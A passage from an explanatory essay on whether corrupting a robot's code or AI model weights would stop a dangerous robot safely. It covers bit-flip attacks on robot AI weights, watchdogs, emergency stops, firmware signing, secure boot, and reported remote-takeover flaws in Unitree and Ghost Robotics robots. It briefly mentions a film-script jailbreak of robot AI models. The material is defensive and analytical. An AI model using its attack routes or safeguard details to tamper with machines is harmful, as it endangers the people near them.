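Someone facing a dangerous robot would rarely be able to make a selected edit, because it requires an exact copy of the robot's weights. Some research models are public, but commercial makers usually keep theirs private, and further training for a particular robot changes the weights. A list of damaging bits prepared for one model may be useless on another, because the sensitive parts differ between designs. Computing power is probably a smaller obstacle, since Gao and colleagues ran all their simulated experiments on a single high-end graphics processor.

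That leaves random edits, whose effect depends on the number format of the model's weights, which nobody can see from outside the robot. A few hundred random bit flips would probably change nothing important in a model with 8-bit weights, but a few dozen would probably ruin one with 16-bit weights. Even then, the saboteur couldn't predict whether the arm would stop or lunge.

As with ordinary code, a person who can edit the weights file would do better to delete it, because the model usually can't start without it after a restart. Overwriting the file with random numbers is riskier, because a file of the right size and format may load without an error, and the model may then send commands to the motors.

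## Does a robot with broken software stop safely?

Breaking a robot's software doesn't necessarily stop the robot. For example, the models that researchers damaged with bit flips kept producing movement commands. The motors' response depends on how the software fails and on the devices between the software and the motors. Corrupting the software therefore stops only some robots safely, and a bystander usually can't tell which ones.

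### Crashes, hangs and wrong commands

When a program crashes, it ends and sends nothing more. A program that hangs stays in memory but makes no progress, for instance because it is waiting for a reading from a dead sensor. A program with silent wrong output keeps running and sends bad commands without reporting an error. In a controlled stop, the software or a separate device detects a fault and brings the machine to a safe state through steps its designers planned.

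The ten-line speed controller described earlier can't make a controlled stop, because none of its lines checks for a fault. The misspelled name makes it crash. If the wheel sensor stops responding, the program may hang at line 5. The plus sign makes it send wrong commands while the log keeps recording "speed updated".

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, provide some evidence of how often each outcome occurs. They searched ten open-source projects built on the Robot Operating System for interaction bugs, meaning faults in how a robot's components work with each other, with the hardware or with the surroundings. They found 364, examined a random third of them (121) and could establish the effect of 86:

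| Effect on the robot | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Software crashed | 27 |
| Robot could not start its task | 11 |
| Robot ignored or rejected the task | 4 |
| Wrong picture of itself or its surroundings | 16 |
| Faulty plan or path | 9 |
| Action did not match the command | 8 |
| Faulty collision warnings | 4 |
| Robot could not end its action properly | 7 |

The software crashed or the robot never began its task in 42 of the 86 cases. In the other 44, the robot could still act, but on bad information, along a bad path or without a proper way to finish. Developers had noticed, reported and fixed all of these bugs. Crashes are hard to miss, so faults that only make a robot behave oddly are probably more common than the table suggests. The bugs were accidents, whereas a saboteur who can read the code could aim for a crash.

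An edited program that starts without crashing may well keep working. In *Using Dynamic Binary Instrumentation to Detect Failures in Robotics Software*, Katz, Timperley and Le Goues (2022) made single changes to the code of ArduPilot, a popular open-source autopilot, and ran each version through three simulated missions. They discarded versions that failed to compile and runs that crashed immediately. Of the remaining 1,778 runs, 1,658 (93%) followed the correct course.

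In an earlier experiment, the same researchers planted a fault in the autopilot's code for drones. One flight command overwrote part of the memory, which had no visible effect until a different command tried to read that part. Sabotage like this would take effect at a moment nobody chose, possibly while the drone was above a crowd.

### Why a motor can keep turning after the program stops

If the main program crashes or hangs, the motors stop getting new commands but still have power. The program normally sends each motor controller a target, such as a speed, and the controller adjusts the current many times a second to meet it. Many controllers keep their last target until they receive a new one.

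Keeping the last target makes sense in normal use because messages arrive at intervals, and some arrive late or not at all. If the motor went slack at every gap, the robot would jerk or drop what it was holding. But a controller that stores only the target has no record of when it arrived, so a command from a program that crashed a minute ago has the same effect as a new one.

In two of the bugs Chen and colleagues studied, the robot kept moving after its software failed. In one, the navigation software failed to handle an error, and the robot kept following its last velocity command. In the other, a user pressed "cancel" during a journey, and the request crashed the control module. This stopped the software in the sense that the sabotage proposal requires, but the robot continued to move even after it had hit an obstacle.

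On other robots, the firmware lets the joints go slack when commands stop, so an arm would fall under its own weight.

### How a watchdog turns silence into a stop

Designers deal with the problem of old commands by adding a watchdog, a separate timer that stops the machine when the main program no longer sends a regular signal. The timer might count down from 0.5 seconds, and each signal resets it. If the program crashes or hangs, the signals stop, the timer reaches zero, and the watchdog cuts power to the motors or applies the brakes. On many industrial arms, a spring closes the brake unless an electric current holds it open, so a loss of power also stops the arm.

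Watchdogs can work at several levels. *AGILOped* (2025) describes a small research humanoid in which each motor's internal controller stops the motor after more than 100 milliseconds without a connection. *ZeloS* (2025) describes a research vehicle with a central watchdog that stops all the drive modules if an important message doesn't arrive in time. Each drive module also stops by itself if it no longer receives commands from the centre. A separate system can remove the motors' torque when somebody presses an emergency switch.

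The time limit determines how far a robot travels before it begins to brake. For a robot moving at speed *v*, with a watchdog limit of *t* and a braking deceleration of *a*, the total distance is:

distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2*a*)

At 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, a robot with a 0.5-second watchdog can travel 0.75 m before it starts braking. If it then slows by 2 metres per second every second, it needs another 0.56 m to stop, for a total of about 1.3 m. A 0.1-second watchdog would cut the total to about 0.7 m. Without a watchdog, the robot covers 15 m in ten seconds and continues until it hits something, runs out of power or receives a new command. These figures assume a steady speed, and a robot whose last command was to accelerate would go further.

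Real machines may also take longer to stop than their designers intended. *CoEvolve* (2026) reports a test in which two humanoids were supposed to carry a load 0.25 m together. The stop command was sent when the load had moved 0.19 m, and the robots' software responded within about 15 milliseconds, but the load travelled another 0.47 m. The researchers recorded only one such run and couldn't identify the cause, but it is a reason not to assume that a robot stops moving as soon as its software stops.

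A more basic limitation of a watchdog is that it acts only when the program's regular signal stops. A program that sends dangerous commands but keeps sending the signal will never trigger it. The watchdog can even miss a hang if the part of the program that controls movement freezes while another part keeps sending the signal. Careful designers therefore make the signal depend on the control loop finishing its work on time.

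Wrong output that triggers no error is much harder to detect. Katz and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise faulty runs of the autopilot from low-level measurements, such as the number of instructions executed. It was right 95% of the time when it had data from the whole run. At checkpoints during the run, its accuracy was mostly between 50% and 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. A warning after the run can help a developer, but it comes too late to protect anyone near the robot.

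### Faults in a surgical robot

Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2015) ran the most direct test of what a robot does when its control software goes wrong. In *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems*, they deliberately introduced faults into the software of RAVEN II, a research robot for remote surgery. A surgeon moves controls at a console, and the software turns those movements into motor commands every millisecond.

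RAVEN II has a separate safety controller, a small industrial computer that operates the brakes. The main software sends it a signal that switches on and off at a regular rate. If the software hung, the signal would stay either on or off, and in both cases the safety controller would put the robot into an emergency stop. The brakes are also on whenever the surgeon's foot is off the pedal, and the robot can't start moving until someone presses a physical start button.

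The researchers changed values at 25 places in the software, such as the surgeon's hand position or the current for a motor, while the robot replayed a recorded surgical movement. They did this in 2,146 runs covering 45 scenarios. Most of the faults had no visible effect, or had effects that the logging system failed to record in full because the robot hung or stopped. The runs therefore don't yield an overall failure rate. For the 23 scenarios that involved corrupted console inputs or a corrupted control algorithm, Alemzadeh and colleagues report these outcomes:

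| Outcome | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| Unintended movement, collision or damage | 6 |
| Software detected the fault and the robot made an emergency stop | 9 |
| Robot hung harmlessly with its brakes on | 4 |
| No effect | 3 |

These categories add up to 22, and the paper doesn't explain what happened in the remaining scenario.

Some of the unintended movements were violent. When the researchers replaced the motor commands with a fixed value, both arms jumped abruptly and cables broke on each. Repairing a single cable took almost an hour. In another case, the software occasionally received a false speed of zero while the robot was moving into its starting position, and the instruments overshot and hit the surface below. The instruments also vibrated and moved unexpectedly when the researchers' own tools slowed the control software slightly, making it miss its one-millisecond deadline.

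The safe outcomes depended on the watchdog and the safety controller. In the nine scenarios that ended in an emergency stop, a check in the main software detected a motor command above a safe limit and cut off the regular signal, and the safety controller then applied the brakes. In the four harmless hangs, the robot was stuck in a state where the safety controller keeps the brakes on. Faults in communication between the main software and the other parts mostly had a similar result. In 17 scenarios, the robot would not start, stopped moving or no longer responded to the surgeon, although a few of these faults also damaged it.

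This is good evidence for the second premise when a robot has such a controller and the fault interrupts the regular signal that the controller monitors. It is much weaker evidence for other faults, because the check on motor commands ran inside the software under test. The safety controller could not measure the commands itself and received no feedback from the motors or brakes. If a fault had disabled the check but left the regular signal running, nothing would have triggered the safety controller.

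RAVEN II is a single research machine, and a newer or commercial robot may have better protection. The researchers also chose faults they thought were likely to be dangerous, so 6 in 23 isn't the chance that a random edit causes harm. But they found similar events in American accident reports on the da Vinci, a commercial surgical robot. In one from 2011, an instrument moved in a way the surgeon did not intend, and the patient had a small bleed.

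### Machines that cannot simply stand still

Even a watchdog that works perfectly helps only if stopping is safe, which depends on the machine and what it is doing at the time. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) compare walking robots with factory arms and wheeled vehicles in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. An arm or a cart that loses power coasts or brakes to a standstill and stays there without any energy or computation, but a humanoid that loses power mid-step falls over.

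A drone with several rotors is an even clearer case, since it stays up only while its motors run and its software keeps it level. If the motors cut out at 20 m, the drone hits the ground in about two seconds at roughly 70 km/h, ignoring air resistance. It is safe once it has landed, but it needs working control software to land safely.

A surgical robot that freezes may leave an instrument inside the patient. Surgeons get no sense of touch through the robot, which can make a stuck instrument hard to remove without tearing tissue. In one report, a da Vinci robot failed about three and a half hours into an operation on the pancreas with errors the team could not clear, and the surgeons had to switch to open surgery. Alemzadeh and colleagues counted 488 reported system errors that interrupted a procedure, and in 61.5% of those cases the team switched to a different kind of surgery.

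A car that stops abruptly in a fast lane becomes an obstacle for the cars behind it, so automotive engineers aim for a minimum risk condition, a state in which the remaining danger is acceptable. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, give the example of a self-driving car that pulls over to the roadside. The car still needs most of its software to do this, because it has to find a gap, steer and brake. Cutting power to a stationary arm may also be dangerous if the arm is holding something heavy, because it may release the load (*Physical AI*, 2026).

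People who propose sabotage usually imagine humanoids, which are among the hardest robots to stop. Ding and colleagues tested a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, as it carried small cubes between two workstations. They interrupted its link to the safety system in four ways, three times each. The watchdog responded every time, and the robot came to a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. With only twelve trials, the true failure rate could be as high as about one in five.

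Much of the delay was mechanical. After receiving the command, the robot took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop walking, depending partly on where it was in its stride. If one foot is in the air, the robot has to put it down in the right place before it can stand still, and stopping too abruptly can make it fall.

In all twelve trials, the researchers cut only the robot's contact with the outside, so its balancing software stayed intact. If a saboteur damages that software, the watchdog cannot stop the robot safely. It can cut the power, which makes the robot fall, or order a balanced stop, which the robot can no longer perform.

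In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) measured how often a humanoid with intact software can stop upright. They trained a neural network to stop a simulated G1, and it succeeded from 96.4% of 179,650 starting poses and speeds taken from recordings of human movement. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 metres per second, but somewhere between 2 and 3 metres per second the robot began to reach states it could not recover from.

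Stopping a robot is much more dangerous at some moments than the average suggests. In a second set of simulations, the researchers triggered the stop near the riskiest point of each of 59 movements, including dancing, fighting and running. The robot failed to stop safely in 45 of 50 attempts during the movements that their system rated hardest, and in 9 of 510 during those rated easier, which made up most of the set. A frightened person would most want to stop a humanoid that is moving fast, but such a robot is also the most likely to fall on somebody when its software fails.

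### Preparing a robot to fail with less harm

A robot can do better than freeze or collapse if its designers have prepared for failure. Long and colleagues built a system that makes two separate estimates of whether the robot can still stop upright. If both are favourable, it attempts an upright stop. Otherwise it makes the joints resist movement so that the robot falls in a more controlled way. Sun and colleagues use a similar estimate before anything has gone wrong. Their monitor continually predicts the probability that the robot could stop safely from its present state, and triggers a stop if that probability falls below a set threshold.

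Both methods need working software at the moment of the stop. In *Failing Gracefully* (2026), Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues at George Mason University propose a way to reduce harm even when nobody detects or prevents the failure. A household robot would choose its movements as if it might fail at any moment. When carrying hot water past a person, for example, it would hold the bottle on the side away from them.

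Their method gives each possible path a cost, which the robot tries to minimise:

cost = Σ over time steps [ movement cost + *w* × Σ (*P* × *S*) ]

*P* is the probability that a part of the robot, or something it is carrying, would hit a particular object or person if the robot failed at that moment. *S* is how severe the collision would be, and the inner sum covers every such pairing. The weight *w* sets how much extra movement the robot should accept for a given reduction in harm. The formula leaves out the probability that the robot fails because the method assumes some failures are inevitable.

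Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on four paths for a simulated arm stacking one object on another. They ran each path 60 times with a 25% chance that the arm would drop its load at a random moment. Objects on the table had a severity of 2 or 10.

| Path | Movement cost | Predicted harm | Average harm in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 5.6 |
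| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 0.27 |

Path 3 required only 6% more movement than path 2, the shortest, and caused about a fourteenth of the harm. This suggests that a robot could sometimes make its failures much less dangerous with little extra movement. The formula correctly predicted which paths would be best and worst, but it rated path 1 slightly safer than path 3, and path 1 turned out to be about eight times as harmful. Each path had only about 15 drops, so chance may explain part of the difference. The test also covered only dropped objects, and it assumed that the robot already had a complete list of everything around it and how fragile each thing was.

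This approach could make sabotage safer because the precaution is already in place when the software fails. A bottle on the far side of the robot stays there whether the program crashes or somebody deletes it. But a robot plans this way only if its makers programmed it to and its planning still works as they intended. A robot that has become dangerous because of a bad plan may already have moved to a place where any failure would do harm.

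### Is any stop better than a dangerous robot?

Supporters of sabotage can reasonably reply that when a robot is about to kill someone, stopping it matters far more than avoiding a fall or a broken arm.

The reply is right when the harm from leaving the robot alone is both severe and nearly certain, and the edit actually cuts off the motors. It holds most clearly for a cart or a fixed arm with brakes and a watchdog, since these stay safely still without power. It can also hold for a humanoid or a drone if nobody is underneath or within reach when it falls. For example, it is better to bring a drone down over an empty field than to let it fly into a crowd.

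However, the reply assumes that the choice is between a dangerous robot and a stopped one. An edit may also do nothing, or leave a robot that moves without control. Let *q* be the probability that the robot will cause serious harm if everyone leaves it alone, and suppose that uncontrolled movement would be just as harmful. Purely as an illustration, take the outcomes of the 22 RAVEN II scenarios as probabilities: 13 in 22 for a safe stop, 3 in 22 for no effect and 6 in 22 for uncontrolled movement. Measured in units of that serious harm, the expected harm is:

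- without sabotage: *q*
- with sabotage: (3/22) × *q* + 6/22

Sabotage reduces the expected harm only if *q* is greater than 6/19, or about 32%. It cuts the expected harm from 1 to about 0.41 for a robot that is certain to attack, but raises it from 0.10 to about 0.29 for one that is behaving strangely and has a 10% chance of hurting someone. The threshold would be lower if uncontrolled movement were less harmful than a deliberate attack, which seems likely for a small robot in a large room. It would be higher for a machine without RAVEN II's watchdog and safety controller, because fewer of its failures would end in a safe stop.

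Somebody deciding whether to sabotage a robot would need to know whether it has a watchdog, what its motor firmware does with an old command and whether its brakes engage without power. The maker knows this and can test it in advance, but a bystander would have to guess, and a wrong guess could leave a heavy machine moving uncontrolled.

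## How deployed systems keep altered code from running

The third premise of the sabotage argument is that the person who must stop the robot can edit its code and get the altered code to run in time. Getting it to run may be harder than making the edit, because manufacturers of robots, cars and computers expect tampering and build in checks that stop altered code from running.

*Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that a device should protect its firmware against unauthorised changes, detect any that get through, and recover by restoring a good version. Regenscheid's 2017 public draft covers personal computers, servers and network equipment, and suggests that the same principles should suit most other devices.

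### Before the code leaves the developer

Deleting the decimal point from the gain in the ten-line speed controller turns 0.5 into 05. In the C version, the robot then swings between 0.8 and 1.0 metres per second instead of holding 0.9.

To edit the source code, that person needs an account with permission to change it. Many companies also require a colleague to approve each change. The reviewer sees the old line next to the new one, so a missing decimal point would be hard to overlook if it were the only change, but much easier to overlook among 2,000 other changed lines.

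Automated tests come next. The edited robot is always 0.1 metres per second away from its target speed, so it would fail a test that tolerates an error of 0.05 and pass one that tolerates 0.15. Tests are a particular problem for a saboteur because an edit that stops the robot outright fails every test of movement. An edit that passes is either harmless or harmful only in situations the tests don't cover, and the saboteur can't count on one of those arising when somebody needs the robot to stop.

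Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security* (2024) describes how the company checks changes to the software of its four-legged robot, Spot. Engineers review the code, use tools that search it for mistakes without running it, and test the complete system. They also field-test each new feature. A simple bug fix can skip the design phases but must still pass the system tests. The white paper covers release 4.0 of Spot's software, and some details may have changed by release 5.1, which The Robot Report covers in *Boston Dynamics releases Spot and Orbit 5.1 with new Spot Cam* (2026).

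Source code still has to be compiled after it is approved. If developers compiled releases on their own laptops, one of them could get a harmless version approved and then compile a different one. A controlled build avoids this by using a dedicated machine that takes only approved code. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) cites in-toto, a framework for checking that this happened. Each step in the process produces a signed record of its input and output files, so anyone can confirm that the compiler used exactly what the reviewer approved.

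### How one deleted character invalidates a signature

A finished program gets a digital signature, which depends on a hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed size. In a toy version, start from zero and, for each character, multiply the running total by 31, add the character's standard code number and keep the last three digits. The codes for "0", "." and "5" are 48, 46 and 53. The two versions of the gain then give different hashes:

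- "0.5": 48, then 48 × 31 + 46 = 1,534, which becomes 534, then 534 × 31 + 53 = 16,607, which becomes **607**
- "05": 48, then 48 × 31 + 53 = 1,541, which becomes **541**

The maker signs the hash with a private key, a number it keeps secret. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used signature method, let the private key be 619 and the public key be the pair 3 and 1,003. To sign the hash, 607, the maker raises it to the power 619, divides by 1,003 and keeps the remainder, 720, as the signature. The maker sends the signature out with the program.

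The robot holds only the public key. It cubes 720 to get 373,248,000 and divides by 1,003, which leaves a remainder of 607. It also hashes the program it received. If that program contains "0.5", the hash is also 607 and the robot accepts the program. If somebody has deleted the decimal point, the hash is 541 and the robot rejects the program.

To make the robot accept the edited version, an attacker would need a signature whose cube leaves a remainder of 541. In the toy version, they could try all 1,003 possibilities. The toy hash is also weak, because about one altered program in a thousand would match by chance. SHA-256, a standard hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. Regenscheid's draft requires signatures at least 112 bits strong, meaning that breaking one takes about 2¹¹² operations. A computer performing a trillion operations a second would need about 160 trillion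 years.

### What the updater checks

The robot's updater should check the signature before replacing anything. In one arrangement from Regenscheid's draft, the device copies the new version to a spare area of storage, verifies it there and only then makes that area active. An image with the missing decimal point would fail the check, and the robot would keep its previous program.

Boston Dynamics packs all of Spot's software into one release file and signs the whole file, so nobody can replace a single component on its own. *Stretch Security* (2025), the company's data sheet for its Stretch robot, describes the same kind of signature check before installation. On both robots, the owner decides when to install an update.

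An old release's signature stays valid after a newer version comes out, so someone could offer the robot an old release with a known fault and it would pass the signature check. To prevent this, the device can store a version number in protected memory. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses the chips that run AI models, describes devices that accept only firmware with a version number above the stored value. If the stored value is 7, the device rejects version 6 even if its signature is valid. According to Nordic Semiconductor's *Rollback protection in TF-M secure boot*, a chip without a trustworthy counter of this kind may still allow its software to be replaced with a valid older version.

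Car updates are harder to secure because each car contains many small computers and different cars need different software. Uptane (2017), a presentation of an open standard for vehicle updates, explains that earlier systems could either tailor updates to each car on demand or withstand a break-in at the update server, but not both. Tailoring updates on demand requires a signing key on a connected server, where an intruder might reach it.

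Uptane uses two stores of signed information. The first lists every approved program and is signed with keys kept offline. The second specifies which programs each car should install and is signed with online keys. If the car checks both stores, an intruder who takes over the second can choose among approved programs but can't introduce a new one.

Version 2.1.0 of the Uptane standard divides signing into roles. The holder of one role signs the hash and size of each program, and the holder of another can withdraw a key that is no longer safe. Some small controllers can't verify anything, and under the compliance conditions in version 1.1.0 they cannot receive updates over the air.

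### Secure boot and the hardware root of trust

The updater's checks don't help if somebody changes the robot's storage directly. Secure boot covers this case by checking the software every time the robot starts. Each stage of the start-up process verifies the signature on the next stage before running it.

The sequence has to begin with a root of trust, which no earlier stage can verify. According to Regenscheid's draft, everything else depends on it behaving correctly, because nothing could detect its misbehaviour. Makers often put it in memory that nobody can rewrite, but this also prevents them from fixing its bugs. *SoK* (2025), a review of security in humanoid robots, cites NVIDIA's Jetson computers as an example. Their start-up code is built into the chip, and fuses on the chip record which signing key it should accept.

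On Spot, firmware from Intel and the motherboard's manufacturer verifies the core of the operating system, which Boston Dynamics signs. The operating system then loads the robot's other programs from a read-only part of the disk and verifies the data on every read. Hashing the whole disk each time would be far too slow, so Spot uses a hash tree. The disk's contents are divided into blocks, and each block has a hash. In the simplest kind of tree, pairs of hashes are hashed together, then pairs of the results, until one hash remains, and the maker signs only that one. With about a million blocks, the robot can verify any block by hashing it and then calculating 20 more hashes, because 2²⁰ is about a million. If the result doesn't match the signed hash, Spot discards the data and stops operating.

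Spot also has a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that keeps a running record of the firmware and settings the robot uses to start. For each component, the chip updates the record as follows:

new record = hash(old record, hash of the component)

Every value depends on all the earlier ones, so changing one character in any of these components changes the final record. The TPM holds the key to the robot's encrypted disk and releases it only if the record matches the one from the factory. Boston Dynamics says the TPM on Stretch also withholds the disk key if secure boot fails.

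The same kind of record makes remote attestation possible, in which a device proves to another machine what it is running. The other machine sends a random number, and the device's security chip signs it together with the record. The random number stops a tampered device from reusing an answer it gave when it was intact. If the record isn't on a list of approved values, the operator knows something has changed.

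Attestation stops a robot only if somebody acts on the result. It usually describes the software as it was at start-up. *A Runtime Decentralized Attestation and Coordinated Repair Framework for Securing Automotive ECUs* (2026) proposes extending it to vehicle controllers that are already running.

### Protecting memory and learned weights

Error-correcting memory handles accidental bit flips in the copy of the code the robot is using, which a signature on the stored file can't detect. A common design adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. Seven of the check bits record whether different, overlapping sets of bits contain an odd or even number of ones. When a single bit flips, the combination of failed checks identifies it, and the memory flips it back. Seven check bits allow 2⁷ = 128 combinations, enough to cover the 71 possible error positions and the case of no error. With the eighth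 check bit, the memory can also detect that two bits have flipped, but it can't locate them. Three or more flips in the same 72-bit group may go undetected, or the memory may "correct" the wrong bit.

The check bits increase memory use by 12.5%, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' estimate for protecting every weight. They would have allowed the system to repair the three hardware bit flips that disabled OpenVLA, if each flip was in a different group of 64 bits.

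Error-correcting memory doesn't protect against software that writes a new value in the normal way, because the memory calculates new check bits for whatever it receives. In Gao and colleagues' test on a real robot arm, it would have stored the altered weights as valid data.

A maker can also sign a file of learned weights, so that changing even one bit would invalidate the signature. But weights are data, so a robot whose maker signs only programs would load altered weights without warning. At one gigabyte per second, hashing 7 billion 16-bit weights takes about 14 seconds, which is tolerable at start-up but far too slow to repeat before each movement. A model with a valid signature can still be unsafe. The robots that Barez and colleagues persuaded with a film script would have passed every check of their weights.

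### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows who approved the code and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the code works. If the reviewer and the tests had both missed the deleted decimal point, the maker would have signed the hash 541, and every robot would have accepted the faulty code. The file that crashed Windows computers in July 2024 came from CrowdStrike itself, so checking its origin would not have prevented the crashes.

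Harmful code can also enter before the maker signs the firmware. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a study of attacks on laser range sensors, notes that a compromised supplier can deliver harmful firmware with a valid signature, which then passes every later check.

A thief who obtains the signing key can also get altered code to run. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls protecting keys one of the hardest parts of distributing software, and says developers are more likely to lose a key than to leak it. Boston Dynamics keeps the keys for Spot's secure boot in a hardware security module, a device that uses keys without revealing them, and does not let outside suppliers hold them.

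The Update Framework, an open design for software updates, can require several signatures on one release. Morphir's *Tool release metadata v1*, a specification for distributing developer tools, uses version 1.0.36 of the framework. Suppose a release needs signatures from three of five keys, and thieves have a 5% chance of stealing any given key in a year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that they steal at least three is about 0.12%, compared with 5% if there were only one key. The benefit is smaller when one company stores all five keys in the same way, because one break-in might expose them all.

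Requiring several signatures also limits what a single insider can do. Without such a rule, an employee with signing rights can approve harmful code alone, and the robot cannot detect that the approval was dishonest. Logs may later show who approved the code, but the robot may already have run it.

Most of these checks run when the robot installs or loads software, so they may miss a change made in memory after start-up. Regenscheid's draft therefore requires devices to isolate their most important firmware from other software while it runs. According to Boston Dynamics, restarting Spot would remove a temporary change of this kind.

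Settings are difficult to protect because owners need to change them. Suppose the speed controller reads its limit from a settings file, and somebody changes it from 1.5 metres per second to 15, which is still a valid number in the right format. Regenscheid's draft recommends checking that new values fall within set bounds and requiring an administrator to authorise the change. A maximum of 2 would block 15 but allow 1.9 in a room where only 0.5 is safe. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* reports that signatures often don't cover calibration tables either, although these affect what a sensor measures.

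Intact software can also act on false inputs. According to the study, a vehicle's main computer usually has secure boot, but its sensors may not. If a sensor can't prove what firmware it is running, the main computer has to trust the sensor's measurements without proof. A saboteur could exploit this to feed a robot false measurements, but the robot may keep moving.

### When the check itself disables the robot

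Integrity checks can disable a robot, which is what a saboteur wants. Regenscheid's draft allows a device to stop operating until an administrator intervenes if it detects corruption it can't repair. Boston Dynamics says that Spot would not operate if somebody managed to make a lasting change to its software.

This makes the first premise of the sabotage argument much stronger for such robots. In ordinary programs, a large share of small edits have no noticeable effect. A robot that checks a signed hash rejects the program if even one letter in a log message has changed, so the saboteur doesn't need to understand the code or choose the right line.

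But the saboteur first has to change the robot's storage, which encryption and a closed casing make difficult. The change then takes effect only when the robot restarts or next reads the damaged part, so a program already in memory may keep running until then. A robot with a good backup may restore it and carry on. How the robot stops also matters, but Boston Dynamics' white paper doesn't describe what happens to a walking Spot when one of these checks fails.

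### The access a saboteur would need

On a robot with all of these measures, what a person could change would depend mainly on their position:

| Person | What they could change | What would still stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander without an account | Almost nothing | Login, signatures and encryption |
| Owner's administrator | Settings, add-on software and the timing of updates | The robot installs only signed releases |
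| One of the maker's developers | Source code | Review, tests, the controlled build and signing |
| Employee with signing rights | Any software in a release | Other signers, if the maker requires them, and the owner's decision to install |
| Specialist with the robot in a workshop | Possibly the storage or hardware | Physical protections and the time needed to defeat them |

The protection is weaker against someone with physical access to the robot. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes secure boot as harder to circumvent than ordinary software protections but not completely resistant to physical attack. Boston Dynamics designed Spot mainly to withstand short periods of physical access, and accepts that someone who kept a stolen robot indefinitely might find new weaknesses. This is little help to a person facing a moving robot, because they would have to immobilise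 it before they could take it to a workshop.

The people whose access would be most useful for sabotage usually have better ways to stop the robot. An administrator can log in and order it to stop, which is quicker and more predictable than changing its settings. If the robot does not respond to that order, the administrator's right to install signed releases helps little unless the maker has already prepared one that disables the robot.

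The maker could write and sign such a release, but probably not within the minutes an emergency allows. Someone would have to make the change, test that it stopped the robot safely, build it and sign it. For Spot, the owner's administrator would then have to upload the file, and the robot would have to restart to apply it. Boston Dynamics controls the signing keys, but it can't use the normal update process to disable a Spot if the owner doesn't install the update.

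## How well robots in use are protected, and what the law requires

Many robots in use are less well protected than Spot is on paper. Security researchers have taken full control of several commercial robots over a wireless link, without the owner's password. Somebody near such a robot could alter its code, as the third premise of the sabotage argument requires. But anyone who wants to use the robot to hurt people could exploit the same weakness.

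### Flaws in the Unitree G1 EDU

The G1 EDU is a version of the Unitree G1, the humanoid whose stops Ding and colleagues timed. On 27 August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two separate ways to take it over remotely, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). Each gave him root access (unrestricted administrator control) to the computer that runs the robot's movement. The public catalogue of software flaws lists them as CVE-2026-76639 and CVE-2026-76640. An attacker could exploit the first from the robot's local network and the second from within Bluetooth range.

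The same computer controls the cameras, speakers and motors, so root access gives control of the whole robot, according to the Russian magazine Хакер. In *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, Paganini (2026) quotes Laflamme as saying that an intruder could tamper with the movement software, replace AI models and "disable collision detection and other safety checks". The robot weighs about 90 pounds (41 kg).

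Someone with this access could do what the sabotage proposal describes, but Laflamme spent about three months studying the robot first. A bystander would need to be carrying a device with his finished tools already on it, and the robot would still need to have the flaws.

In the official records, *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) and *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists all firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected and rates the flaws 8.7 and 7.7 out of 10 for severity. Хакер gives a narrower range, from 1.4.5 to 1.5.2 on one hardware version, and reports that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots. The Hacker News notes that Unitree sells the G1 and the G1 EDU as separate models and that nobody has confirmed the flaws in other Unitree robots, whereas Paganini writes as if every G1 were vulnerable.

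Unitree corrected a fault in its cloud service in July 2026, which closed the Bluetooth route to most strangers. The route remained open to anyone who controlled an account linked to the robot or already had its secret key. The flaws in the robot itself took longer to fix, and at the end of August Unitree had published no guidance identifying a firmware version that removed them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Laflamme later said version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, reportedly blocks the Bluetooth attack, but he had not tested it himself.

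Unitree's robots had similar problems before. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes a Bluetooth flaw that gave root access to two of the company's humanoids and two of its robot dogs. *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad pueden ser fácilmente hackeados* (Piacente, 2026) reports on an audit of the G1, which some police departments already use. Piacente notes that the robot relies on fixed keys, so a weakness found in one unit also affects others. The auditors advised buyers to insist on signed firmware.

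That advice addresses a weakness in how Unitree protects its updates. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, outsiders can obtain the key material that protects these updates. They may therefore be able to alter an update and have the robot accept it. The problem appeared to affect every model Unitree was selling on 26 February 2026. On such a robot, a program with one character deleted might pass the check that would stop it on Spot. But according to the entry, there was no publicly documented way to install an altered update without the owner's knowledge, so a bystander would have had no obvious way to do it.

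### Other robots in use

Armed forces and security teams use the Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Spanish researchers found three serious flaws in version 5.5.0 of its controller app. One let anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi network access its controls, including steering and the emergency stop, without a login. Another let an attacker cut off the real operator and prevent them from regaining control. INCIBE's advisory said nobody had reported a fix.

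A rescuer who got onto that network should use the emergency stop, which requires no change to the code. But an attacker could get onto the network first and lock everyone else out.

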